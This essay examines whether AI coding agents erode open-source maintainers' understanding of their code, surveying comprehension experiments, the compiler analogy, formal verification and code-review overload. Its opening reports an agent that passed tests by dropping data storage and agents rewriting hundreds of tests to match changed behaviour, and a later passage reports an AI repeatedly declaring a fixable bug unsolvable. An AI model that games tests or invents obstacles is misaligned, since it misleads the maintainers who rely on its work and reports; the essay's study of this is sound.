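People write tests only for behavior they have thought about. Osmani gives the example of an app in which items turn completely transparent when the user drags them. Nobody had written a test for this because it hadn't occurred to anyone. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed the tests.

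One extra test would have caught the database problem, and test suites do improve this way. But agents also edit the tests. Osmani describes an agent that changes a program's behavior and then updates hundreds of tests to match. The tests all pass, but that is little evidence that the program works correctly until someone has decided which edits were legitimate. More tests can't settle that, because it depends on what the program is supposed to do.

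Some of the practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues cite think the gap in understanding eventually shows up in reliability figures, as teams take longer to recover from failures and more of their changes cause them. One source contrasts a ten-minute fix by somebody who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. By the time these figures worsen, the people who could have explained the code may have left.

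### The compiler analogy

Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, compares an LLM translating English into a programming language to a compiler translating a programming language into instructions for the processor. People once needed the skill of writing those instructions in assembly language, but good compilers made it irrelevant, and nobody today argues that programmers should go back. Programmers rarely read the machine code their compilers produce, and nobody thinks they have lost oversight as a result. If the comparison holds, maintainers could understand their project at the level of prompts and safely ignore the code.

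The usual objection to comparing LLMs with compilers is that a compiler is deterministic, so the same source gives the same result, whereas an LLM may write different code each time. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, answers that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unreliable parts. For example, the order in which parallel threads run varies between runs of a program, and programmers use synchronization to get a dependable result anyway. Haldar's answer is a good one. Randomness makes AI harder to rely on, but the analogy fails for a different reason.

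Keles traces the problem to the prompt, which leaves many choices to the LLM. Even if an LLM never made a mistake and always produced a reasonable implementation, it could respond to a request for a note-taking app with any of a huge number of programs, and you might not notice for months which choices it had made for you. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the smaller example of a request to "add error handling to this function", which could mean catching exceptions, checking the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log.

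Compilers also make choices for the programmer, such as where to place code in memory, but the language definition limits them to choices that preserve what the program means. In C, a call to `malloc` returns either a block of memory of at least the requested size or a null pointer that signals failure. The programmer can rely on this contract and usually doesn't need to know how `malloc` finds the block. Compilers have bugs, and C leaves some behavior undefined, with results that have surprised many programmers. But programmers can consult the language standard to find out whether the compiler or the program is at fault, and no such standard exists for prompts.

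Any correct C compiler will preserve the odd order in which the invented web server's cache removes entries, because the source code specifies it. But the prompt "a cache that removes old entries once a minute" doesn't specify an order, so an agent could sort entries by length, by age or not at all, and any of these would satisfy the request.

The analogy to compilers also fails because of what the project keeps. Developers keep a program's source after compiling it, so they can rebuild the machine code whenever they like. After using a coding agent, they keep the code but usually discard the prompt. The next person who wants to change the feature has to start from that code, which they wouldn't need to understand if the analogy held.

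Saving the prompts would preserve some of the reasons behind the code, but the prompts couldn't serve as source code. A feature typically comes from a long series of prompts, each applied to the code as it stood at the time, with manual corrections in between. Replaying them would probably produce a different program, especially since model updates change the output even at the setting meant to remove randomness, as Trail of Bits notes. Haldar concedes in the essay on cognitive debt that developers usually can't yet throw away agent-written code and regenerate it with confidence, though he thinks they already can for some kinds of apps.

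The analogy to compilers would hold only if the input had a fixed meaning, something checked each output against that meaning, and developers kept the input and made their changes there. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets a specification, could meet all three conditions. In *Prediction*, computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) describes how this might work. A person writes the specification in a formal language, and AI writes the code and a proof that the code satisfies it. A small program then checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, so it doesn't matter how many mistakes the AI makes along the way. Kleppmann says developers could then ignore the code as they now ignore a compiler's output.

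Formal verification used to take far too much work for most projects. Kleppmann cites seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. AI has since made verification more practical. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the project's proof code at a billion lines.

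Compilers still have an advantage over language models. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* mentions CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a machine-checked proof. That proof covers the translation itself, so it applies to any program a developer compiles. Nobody has a comparable proof about a language model, so AI has to provide a new proof for each piece of code, and someone has to decide what each proof should establish.

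That decision can be surprisingly hard. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents a case in which AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The converted library passed its tests, and the AI proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original:

`decompress(compress(data, level)) = data`

The theorem covers every compression level, but only data smaller than 1 GiB. A talk summary on the conference site AI Engineer (2026) points out that the plain-language requirement omits this limit. The equation also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the input. A "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The tests presumably rule this out for the converted library, but only because somebody already knew that a compression library should make data smaller.

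Tolmach and Klaus (2026) caution in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that the bottleneck is now getting those right. Kleppmann expected this shift and considers it progress because writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand.

For an old open-source project, the specification would have to include the undocumented quirks that other programs depend on, and maintainers cannot learn from a proof which quirks those are. Security properties are a better place to start, because people want every library to be free of certain holes, whereas the order in which a server clears its cache is specific to that server. Osmani adds that a specification that fully describes a program is more or less the program. Maintainers who worked this way could stop reading code without losing oversight, but they would need to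 hold the theory of the specification instead.

### Premise 5: Rebuilding is slow, and people without the theory can't judge the AI

Naur thought it was frustrating to build a theory around an existing program, because the new programmer is torn between staying faithful to the old program text, including its obscure parts, and following the different theory they are forming. Ronacher adds in his slides that code also gets harder to clean up once a team understands it less.

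Goedecke disagrees with Naur from experience, having taken over abandoned codebases and learned to work with them effectively. He recommends understanding one path through the program from end to end, then slowly branching out and making careful changes. Naur took his idea of a theory from Ryle, and Goedecke rereads Ryle as allowing a programmer to build one by puzzling out the code. His experience is convincing evidence that revival is possible, though he agrees that it takes time, and he was doing it as a paid engineer at large companies.

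Because AI can explain code on demand, rebuilding a theory is probably a good deal faster now than it was for Naur's programmers. Litt's explainers describe how the system worked before the change, then the basic idea of the change, before showing any code. They then go through the diff in a sensible order, whereas a normal diff lists files alphabetically. Willison writes that several times a day he asks Claude to download a project and explain how part of it works. In the past, he often wouldn't have bothered even to get such software running.

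People who no longer understand the code may not be able to rely on such explanations. Willison quotes Florian Herrengt's sketch of a team on its fourth attempt to fix the same bug. The programmer who worked on the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and asks Claude. Two people then watch a wall of text fill the screen, and neither knows "whether any of it is true". Herrengt is describing a type of situation rather than a documented incident, but many programmers will recognize it.

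A model's explanation of what code does is fairly easy to check. To find out whether a function runs twice per request, for example, a maintainer can run the program and count. It is much harder to check an explanation of why someone wrote the code a certain way, as the cache's odd sorting showed. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that AI may invent a confident-sounding reason. Another calls generated explanations a useful starting point but no substitute "for the team deciding what it believes".

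Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had the opposite experience to Herrengt's team. In an August 2026 commit message, which Willison also quotes, he describes a miserable debugging session on a graphics driver in which an AI did much of the grunt work. Several times the AI concluded that the problem was unsolvable and proposed writing a report instead, but Torvalds told it to continue, and they found the fix. He credits his own stubbornness, but his decades of work on Linux presumably also helped him see that the AI was wrong, and someone who knew the code less well might have accepted its conclusion.

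Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that a loop could form, in which developers who don't understand their system depend more on AI whose decisions they can't evaluate, and so understand the system even less. They add that nobody has yet investigated whether this happens.

The argument looks weakest for neglected projects, which may have little oversight left to lose. If the last maintainer left years ago, users may be better off with a security fix that nobody fully understands than with no fix. Small improvements also take less work with AI. Willison asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to review all the open issues in his library sqlite-utils and pick out the easiest, and he soon released several small features, including one that users had long wanted. He also thinks LLMs make it much more realistic for people to modify the open-source software they use, a freedom that most of them never had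 time to exercise.

Willison already understood sqlite-utils, however, so he could tell whether the changes were good. For a truly abandoned library, a lot depends on whether a newcomer uses AI to learn the code or only to patch it. Patching may keep the library running for years, but still nobody will be able to answer questions about it. That may well be acceptable for a small abandoned library, but it is harder to accept in a large project with active maintainers and many dependents.

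### Cognitive debt as leverage

Even if all five premises are true, losing some oversight might be worth it. Haldar complains that the word "debt" makes cognitive debt sound bad from the start. People take out mortgages to buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and people in finance call borrowing "leverage", which can multiply gains or ruin the borrower. A startup racing to find customers should take on technical debt, because it may not survive long enough to benefit from perfect code. Haldar thinks teams should look at cognitive debt the same way, by asking what they gain from it and whether they understand the risk.

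Haldar also argues that forgetting is often useful. A theory has to fit in a human brain, so programmers must forget some details, and a good abstraction lets them forget the ones underneath it. In Haldar's view, developers should aim to understand the right layer at the right time, in enough detail for the decision they are making.

This is a sensible standard, and it fits Tavantzis and colleagues' definition of cognitive debt. The loan comparison is less convincing for a large open-source project. Unlike a team with cognitive debt, someone with a mortgage knows how much they owe, and they normally repay it themselves. In open source, the developer who gets a feature merged quickly may be gone when it breaks, leaving the consequences to later maintainers and to users who never agreed to take on the debt. Unlike a startup, which can fail or throw away its first version, an established project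 has usually promised its users that their programs will keep working.

Large open-source projects can still reasonably accept some AI-written features that their maintainers don't yet understand. Maintainers could ship such a feature as an experiment, turned off by default and separate from the rest of the code, and remove it if nobody comes to understand it within a year. They would then know roughly how much unfamiliar code they had accepted and have a way to remove it. They would have neither that knowledge nor a way to back out if the AI-written change were to code that everything else in the project depends on.

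Haldar doesn't recommend borrowing without limit either. He ends the essay by agreeing with Naur that losing the theory of a system is dangerous. Haldar worries most about the present stage, in which agents are good enough to distance programmers from the code but can't yet be trusted with it.

### Which premises are empirical

Researchers can test most of the argument. They can measure whether people who write code understand it better than people who read it (premise 2), and whether reviewers keep up with the volume of AI-written changes (premise 3). They can also ask maintainers to explain or modify code that passes all its tests (premise 4), time how long a new team takes to learn an unfamiliar program with and without AI, and check how well that team spots an AI's mistakes (premise 5). These results could change as models and tools improve. They could also differ between projects, so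 the conclusion follows only for projects where the premises hold. For example, a maintainer who designs a feature, has AI write it in small pieces and spends weeks questioning the result may understand it well.

Premise 1 is partly empirical, because it predicts that projects will make worse changes if their maintainers don't understand the code. But it also depends on what oversight is for. Litt distinguishes understanding code to verify it from understanding it to participate in the project. Verification ends in a yes or no, and agents are getting better at it. If maintainers need oversight only to catch faulty changes, good enough tests and proofs could eventually make premise 1 false.

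Participating in a project means having ideas about what it should do next, and Litt argues that people can't do this well without a rich set of concepts about how the system works. Maintainers also have to refuse features that work but don't belong in the project, and explain these decisions to the people who depend on it. If the purpose of oversight is to direct the project in this way, better verification can't replace it, although maintainers might come to oversee specifications instead of code. Experiments can measure how much understanding maintainers have lost, but the project's community has to decide how much of its direction it wants to leave to people.

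## What studies have measured

Researchers have tested premise 2 more thoroughly than the others. If people learn more about code by writing it than by reading it, those who have AI write their code should understand it less well afterward. Between November 2025 and November 2026, five teams published experiments on this. In each, participants did a programming task with or without AI, then had to show, without AI, what they understood.

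When programmers use AI, researchers need to test the programmers' understanding separately, because a finished task may show only that the AI could do it. Before AI tools, programmers who added a feature to an unfamiliar program had usually understood part of it, so researchers could treat success as a sign of understanding.

### Finding errors in code you just produced

Oertel and colleagues made the closest comparison between writing code and generating it. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each received descriptions of three small programs: one removes the last line break from a text, one turns percentages into grades, and one calculates invoices for different types of customers. Participants wrote one program themselves, wrote another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third.

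The study used a crossover design, in which every participant goes through every condition, so a strong programmer raises the results of all three. The researchers also varied the order of the tasks and which program went with which condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expect a comprehension test might study their code more carefully than usual.

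The researchers then planted errors in the programs, such as a minus in place of a plus, a number off by one, or a reversed condition. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without tools. Each program they had produced contained four errors, and the one they had never seen contained five.

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
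| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modeled time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The modeled times, which adjust for differences between participants and tasks, show that participants understood generated code much better than code they had never seen. The gap between generated and self-written code is smaller and less certain. Participants needed about 22% less time per error in code they had written themselves, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 38%.

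On these figures, AI saved the author about 10 minutes of writing and added 30 seconds to the next reading, so the author would have to reread the program about 20 times before losing any time overall. The real number is probably higher, because people get to know code better each time they read it.

Participants also missed more of the errors in generated code (20%) than in their own (11.5%). With four errors per program, that comes to about one extra missed error for every three programs. This hardly matters in an experiment, but in a widely used web server, the harm from a single missed error could easily outweigh the ten minutes saved.

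The calculation also covers only the author. The code is new to every other maintainer, whether the author or an AI wrote it. Because participants worked alone, the experiment didn't measure what those maintainers lose when the author can't answer their questions.

Part of the advantage of writing code was memory. Participants said they spotted 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% for generated code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall more than comprehension. The difference matters a lot to maintainers, because people probably forget exact lines fairly soon but may remember the reasons for a design for years, as the troubleshooters in Naur's account seem to have done. If writing mostly helps people remember lines, the advantage could vanish long before anyone has to change the code, but if it helps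 them remember reasons, it may be worth more after five years than on the first day. Participants took the test in the same session in which they wrote the code, so the results don't show how long the advantage lasts.

The results are also hard to apply to a large project because the tasks were so small. Each task was to write a single method, a named block of code that does one job. Participants had few design decisions to make and little to learn about how the parts of a system fit together, which is much of what Naur meant by a theory. Three participants saw little or no difference in understanding in tasks this small but expected one in larger programs.

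The AI was also weak by current standards. The researchers ran a compressed version of Qwen3-32B themselves for data protection reasons, and turned off its reasoning mode to get faster answers. When they tested it on the grading task ten times, its first attempt failed every time. Participants who got that task therefore had to find and fix its mistakes, which probably taught them something about the code. A current coding agent would likely solve all three tasks unaided, leaving people with less to learn from. But Oertel and colleagues point out that the effect could also go the other way, because a better model might write code that is closer to what developers expect.

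### When an agent edits the files

A coding agent does work that a chat assistant leaves to people, such as copying code into place and fixing what doesn't fit. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how much people understand when an agent edits their files. They had 54 computer science students program "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half the students used a coding agent. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the game themselves.

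Students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know that a test would follow. Afterward, they answered 12 questions about their own code, of four types:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
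| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first question, so agent users barely recognized their own code. Maintainers can do without this ability, since they can look the code up. Agent users also often couldn't tell what a piece of code was for, even with the code in front of them, which is more worrying for oversight.

On the last question, however, which comes closest to predicting the effect of a change, both groups scored about 75%. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users learn how a website behaves without learning its code. The scores left room for a difference to show, so the second explanation deserves some weight. If it is right, people can lose one part of oversight, knowledge of the code, and still be able to predict what a change will do.

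Agent users also had longer main program files, averaging 125 lines compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because they had completed more of the game. Some of the gap in how well the two groups knew their code may therefore come from the amount of code rather than who wrote it. The problem would remain in a real project, since maintainers have to understand however much code the agent produces.

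The students then had 20 minutes to add another way to win, colored symbols and a reset button. This time, everyone had only the chatbot. Both groups did about equally well, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that two effects had canceled out. Agent users started from more complete games, which raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, but they understood the code less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers could control which tool students used but not how well they understood the code. If the estimates are roughly right, a project could adopt agents, keep delivering features at the same rate and not notice that its maintainers understood the code less well.

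Maintainers also need skills they can apply to code they haven't seen. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people still learn such skills when AI helps them. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions.

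On a 27-point quiz about Trio, participants who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average than those who hadn't. They weren't significantly faster either, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. Five participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues similarly said they knew where to look for planted errors because they had already made mistakes there.

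Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep people away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use it did so anyway, and 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly to avoid this problem, so their experiment compares two ways of using AI. That comparison is more useful to a project that wants to allow AI and have contributors understand their code.

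### Why two experiments found no loss

Contributors to large projects usually add to existing code rather than write new programs. Two experiments that tested this kind of task found no significant difference in understanding.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two features to a web application of 3,818 lines, the first without AI and the second with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they finished the first part of a feature in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the application were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier study of ten undergraduates, also found that students worked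 faster with Copilot. In interviews, those students worried about not understanding how or why its suggestions worked.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used a larger codebase, an online store with 247 files. The 21 students had up to two hours to add user registration, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven of them could use ChatGPT. On a comprehension test that included sketching how the system fit together, students with ChatGPT averaged 59% and those without it averaged 62%.

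The simplest explanation for these results is that the experiments were too small. In the study by Alakmeh and colleagues, scores varied so much within each group that the true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from a loss of 25 percentage points to a gain of 19. That range includes the average gap of about 17 points between agent and chatbot users in the zic-zac-zoe experiment. So the result isn't evidence that AI is harmless, and it doesn't contradict the experiments that found a loss.

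The order of the tasks in the study by Qiao and colleagues may also have hidden a loss of understanding. Every student used Copilot second, after spending up to half an hour in the same codebase. They should have understood it better by then, but their scores didn't rise. Either they had already learned what they could in such a short time, or Copilot kept them from learning more.

The subject of the questions may also matter. Oertel and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues tested people on code they had just produced, where writing was most likely to teach them something. The other two teams asked mostly about a surrounding system that somebody else had written. A student who adds a form to such a system by hand may learn only the part they need, and so may have little understanding to lose by using AI. This explanation would fit all four results, but nobody has tested it. If it is right,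 AI mainly threatens the knowledge a project gets from the author of a feature, which people who work in other parts of the code never had much of.

### What people with better understanding did

Averages can hide large differences in how people use AI. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants into three types. Three were "self-sufficient" and could do everything without AI. Ten were "understanding-gated", meaning they understood the system and made their own plans but struggled to carry them out. Eight were "AI-steered" and couldn't reliably understand the system or plan the change without AI. On the comprehension test, the self-sufficient developers scored 73%, the understanding-gated developers 76%, and the AI-steered developers 36%. Four of the five AI-steered developers who had ChatGPT completed the registration feature, but none of the eight completed any task without ChatGPT.

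These differences don't show that relying on AI made anyone's understanding worse. The researchers used the comprehension results, among other evidence, to assign each person to a type, so a gap in comprehension between the types was almost certain. Three of the AI-steered developers never had AI during the experiment, so using it then can't explain their low scores, which could come from years of relying on AI or simply from less skill.

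Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how participants used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code and pasted in the result. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions to check their understanding. They finished in 24 minutes and scored 86%. Seven participants asked only conceptual questions and fixed their errors themselves. They finished in 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four participants kept asking the assistant to debug or check their code. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest scores, 24% on average.

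The two people who asked follow-up questions needed less than five minutes more than those who pasted the code without reviewing it. If these numbers held up, understanding the code would take little extra time. But groups of two to seven people are far too small for precise conclusions, and the tasks were short, with little to understand.

The other experiments point in a similar direction:

- Among the students with Copilot, those with higher comprehension went back to look at code after writing some of it 10.8 times on average, and the others did so 2.3 times. Students with lower comprehension spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, about three times as much as the rest.
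- Among the agent users who programmed zic-zac-zoe, seven who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. Six who let changes through by simply sending the next request averaged 62%.
- In the experiment with planted errors, people took longer to find errors if more of their program came straight from the AI and if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts.

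However, more skilled people may both work more carefully and understand more. The students who accepted changes file by file had also scored higher on a quiz before the experiment (71% against 60%). To find out whether careful review improves understanding, researchers would have to assign some participants to review carefully and others not to, which none of these five teams did.

Little is certain from these studies. For example, asking an AI for explanations went with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's study, but the six students in the zic-zac-zoe experiment who asked the agent to explain their code averaged only 64%, slightly less than those who copied in the requirements. The results may differ because some people ask out of curiosity and others because they are lost.

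The evidence for writing some of the code yourself is better. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned students to an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that made them write it, and the students who wrote their own code understood it better. Even the students who reviewed the agent's work file by file scored below the average chatbot user, who got about 84% of the questions right. A maintainer who wants to know a feature well would therefore do better to write its central parts by hand than to rely on reading alone. Many developers would find this slow, and no experiment has shown how much of the code they would have to write.

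### Whether people notice the gap

Premise 4 is that a gap in understanding stays hidden while the tests pass. The experiments partly confirm this. Before planting any errors, Oertel and colleagues required each participant's program to pass a set of tests, whether or not AI had helped write it. The tests therefore did not show which participants knew their programs less well.

Developers often had some idea of how well they understood their own code. In the same study, participants rated their understanding of each program from 1 to 5, and each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per error. Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own understanding matched their test scores fairly well. Alakmeh and colleagues asked students how confident they were that they could make a similar change again. The AI-steered students averaged 1.9 out of 5, and the self-sufficient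 students averaged 4.7.

This is mildly encouraging for projects that ask contributors to confirm that they understand their code, because an honest contributor can probably give a useful answer. But self-knowledge has limits, since 18 of the 33 people whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could analyze gave their generated and self-written programs the same score.

Noticing the gap also didn't make people more careful. The screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants checked the two kinds of code. Twenty-five ran the tests on the program they wrote alone, and 27 ran them on the one they wrote with AI. Ten people admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described stopping once the tests passed and leaving the rest to "my future self".

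The zic-zac-zoe students also recognized that they understood less when they used an agent, but they still preferred using one. One asked why anyone should learn all this "when the AI can build it out for you". That is a fair question about a student exercise, but in an open-source project somebody else may have to fix the code later, so contributors who know they don't fully understand their code have little reason to learn it or say so.

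### Real projects and stronger models

In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a well-known trial that measured experienced open-source developers' speed but not their understanding. According to Shen and Tamkin, the trial found that AI slowed the developers down, possibly because they got distracted while waiting for the AI's code.

This result is now dated, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design of its experiment. Balepur and colleagues note that the METR team had recognized flaws such as selection bias. Such bias can arise when developers who benefit most from AI refuse to join a trial that would make them work without it. The trial would then underestimate how much AI helps.

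Maintainers could learn little about oversight from even a perfect measurement of speed. Participants in the experiment with planted errors worked faster with AI and understood their code less. The developers who learned Trio with AI also understood less, but they did not work significantly faster. The students with Copilot worked much faster, with no measurable change in understanding. Maintainers can't infer from a project's output which of these situations it is in.

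Studies of repositories, such as *From Conversation to Contribution*, follow real projects for longer, but they have a similar limitation because they measure the code without measuring what anyone knows about it.

Maintainers would need to understand less of their code if AI could look after a project on its own. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. This standard is much stricter than passing tests, since a maintainer can refuse a change that works. The following month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest among the models it compared.

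The strongest models can already do a good part of the work to a maintainer's standard, but someone still has to recognize the changes that don't meet it. That may well become less necessary as scores rise. Even if models reached a perfect score, the benchmark would still depend on the judgment of a maintainer who understands the project, and it is less clear how new maintainers would gain that understanding if agents had written most of it.

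### The missing measurement

Nobody has measured how maintainers' understanding of a large project changes over several years, from before they start using AI to after. The longest of the five experiments lasted two and a half hours. Most participants were students, no one worked on a project they maintained, and everyone took the tests alone. An open-source project relies on several people who each know different parts, so measuring one person's understanding, even precisely, wouldn't show how much understanding the team had lost.

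The tests also covered only part of what oversight requires. Participants found errors, said what code was for and predicted what would happen if it changed. They didn't have to justify a design decision or explain why they would refuse a change that worked. A maintainer would have needed those abilities to deal with the odd sorting in the web server's cache.

Small losses of understanding might add up over the years, as each poorly understood feature makes the next one harder to follow, or they might fade as maintainers keep working with the code and learn it when they need to. Alakmeh and colleagues worry most about newcomers. They suspect that juniors who rely heavily on AI look productive on simple tasks but fall behind when the work gets harder, a risk they call the "Junior Developer AI Fallacy". They present this as a hypothesis that only longer-term studies could confirm.

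Researchers could run such a study on a real project. They could pick features merged a year or more ago, some written by hand and some with AI, and ask maintainers to explain them and plan a specific change to each. They could then make the change and compare the result with the plan. To score the explanations, they could use the rubrics in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which separately rate how well developers understand a solution and the process that led to it. The hardest part would be finding comparable features, since maintainers may prefer to give AI the routine ones and write the difficult ones themselves.

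It would help to start testing maintainers soon, because a project that waits until they have switched to agents will have no earlier results to compare with. Alakmeh and colleagues expect developers who don't rely on AI to become rarer.

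## Whether code review can keep maintainers informed

Until researchers measure what maintainers know, projects have to rely mostly on code review to keep maintainers informed. Reviewers catch defects before they reach users. They also learn what a change does and why, so its author is no longer the only person who knows. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues calls this transfer of knowledge the "primary outcome" of code review. The contributor guide of Palisadoes, which runs several open-source projects, describes it as a long-term investment. Palisadoes maintainers will help a newcomer with a task even if someone who knows the code could finish it sooner.

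Both jobs get harder when a change takes almost no effort to produce. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine written in Rust. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) explains that opening a PR used to take substantial effort, which reviewers could treat as evidence that the author cared about the project. Now a short prompt is enough. Tidy code no longer shows that anyone was careful, so reviewers have to check things they could once trust the author to have checked. Lamb often finds that AI-generated code works but addresses the wrong problem, addresses one that no user has, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. He notes in a footnote that all three are also common in human PRs, so the main change is how many arrive.

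Code review stops spreading knowledge when a contributor has none to pass on. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) recalls that he used to enjoy reviewing partly because it taught him new techniques. Now his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, which a maintainer could have got by asking an AI directly. He learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn much either.

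Code review has always spread knowledge imperfectly. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of review comments contained suggestions without explanations. But a reviewer who wanted an explanation could usually get one from the person who wrote the code.

### The time it takes to read

If a reviewer can carefully read 200 to 400 lines of code per hour, a feature of 19,000 lines, the size of one that a developer wrote for Node.js with AI, would take about 48 to 95 hours to review. That is one to two and a half weeks of full-time work, or about 10 to 19 weeks for a volunteer with five hours a week. A million lines would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours, which is over 60 weeks of full-time work even at the faster rate.

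These figures depend on the assumed rate, but the real rate varies with the code. Reviewers can skim repetitive tests, but twenty lines of memory management may take an afternoon. The figures also cover only one reading by one person, with no time for questions, revisions, a second approval or starting over. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a thread on the forum for the OCaml programming language, a maintainer describes having to restart a review because the contributor had rebased the entire pull request (rewritten its history) partway through.

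Large projects have always spread knowledge of their code across many people, and they can divide the reading too. Ten reviewers could read a million lines in about 250 hours each. But each reviewer would then know only a tenth of the code, and someone would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

Nineteen thousand lines took just as long to read when people wrote all the code, but they also took a long time to write, so reviewers could read the early parts while the author was still working on the later ones. If an agent produces the whole feature in a few days, reviewers either become the slowest part of the process or read less carefully.

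### DataFusion's queue

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests (PRs) in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first PR more than tripled. One account opened 12 PRs in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted over 500. The automated tests, which used to start within a minute or two, sometimes waited more than seven hours for a free machine.

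The maintainers responded with several changes to their process:

- Contributors without write access may have only three PRs open at a time, not counting drafts, so they have to choose the ones that matter most.
- The project asks AI agents not to open PRs without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close such PRs sooner.
- A script labels "prolific authors" who probably put little effort into each PR. Maintainers close their PRs if they don't answer review comments or if they paste in an agent's replies.
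- Tests for outside PRs run in the contributor's own copy of the repository and use the contributor's computing allowance, which brought the waiting time for the project's own tests back down to minutes.

Most of these measures ration the maintainers' attention or move work back to authors. Only the rule about unanswered comments checks, even roughly, whether the author understands the code. The measures also hadn't shortened the queue by December 1, when Lamb wrote that the number of open PRs was still climbing.

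Lamb has also changed whose work he reviews first. He used to favor newcomers, because the project needed more people to write code and teaching them was an investment in the community. With so many new PRs, it often took him weeks to get back to longtime contributors, and large projects such as better join ordering fell behind. He now prioritizes people who use the software, past contributors, PRs that others have already approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history.

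This is probably the right choice for DataFusion this year, but a newcomer whose PR sits unread for months is less likely to become one of the people who understand the code in 2031. Lamb admits that newcomers face a chicken-and-egg problem and trusts that motivated ones will find a way. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), which examines projects' contribution rules, also warns that limits may make contributing harder for legitimate contributors and says researchers have not yet assessed the effect.

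Lamb describes another problem that may damage oversight more directly. He finds that maintainers increasingly approve PRs seemingly based on a coding agent's approval alone. The project's history then shows that a person reviewed the code, though perhaps nobody read it. Lamb has started going through approved PRs before they are merged to request changes or clarification.

### How much slop maintainers find

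DataFusion could be an extreme case. To see how widespread the problem is, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 of the most popular and mature repositories on GitHub. Maintainers often rename or label PRs they consider slop, so the researchers looked for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam" in titles and labels. Removing 173 false matches left 1,786 PRs from 76 repositories.

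Maintainers flagged 13 of the PRs opened in September 2025, 62 of those from January 2026, and 342 of those from May. The number then stayed about level, with 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end. Authors disclosed their use of AI from the start in only 13.9% of cases, and admitted it after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. About 4% protested when maintainers flagged or closed their PR.

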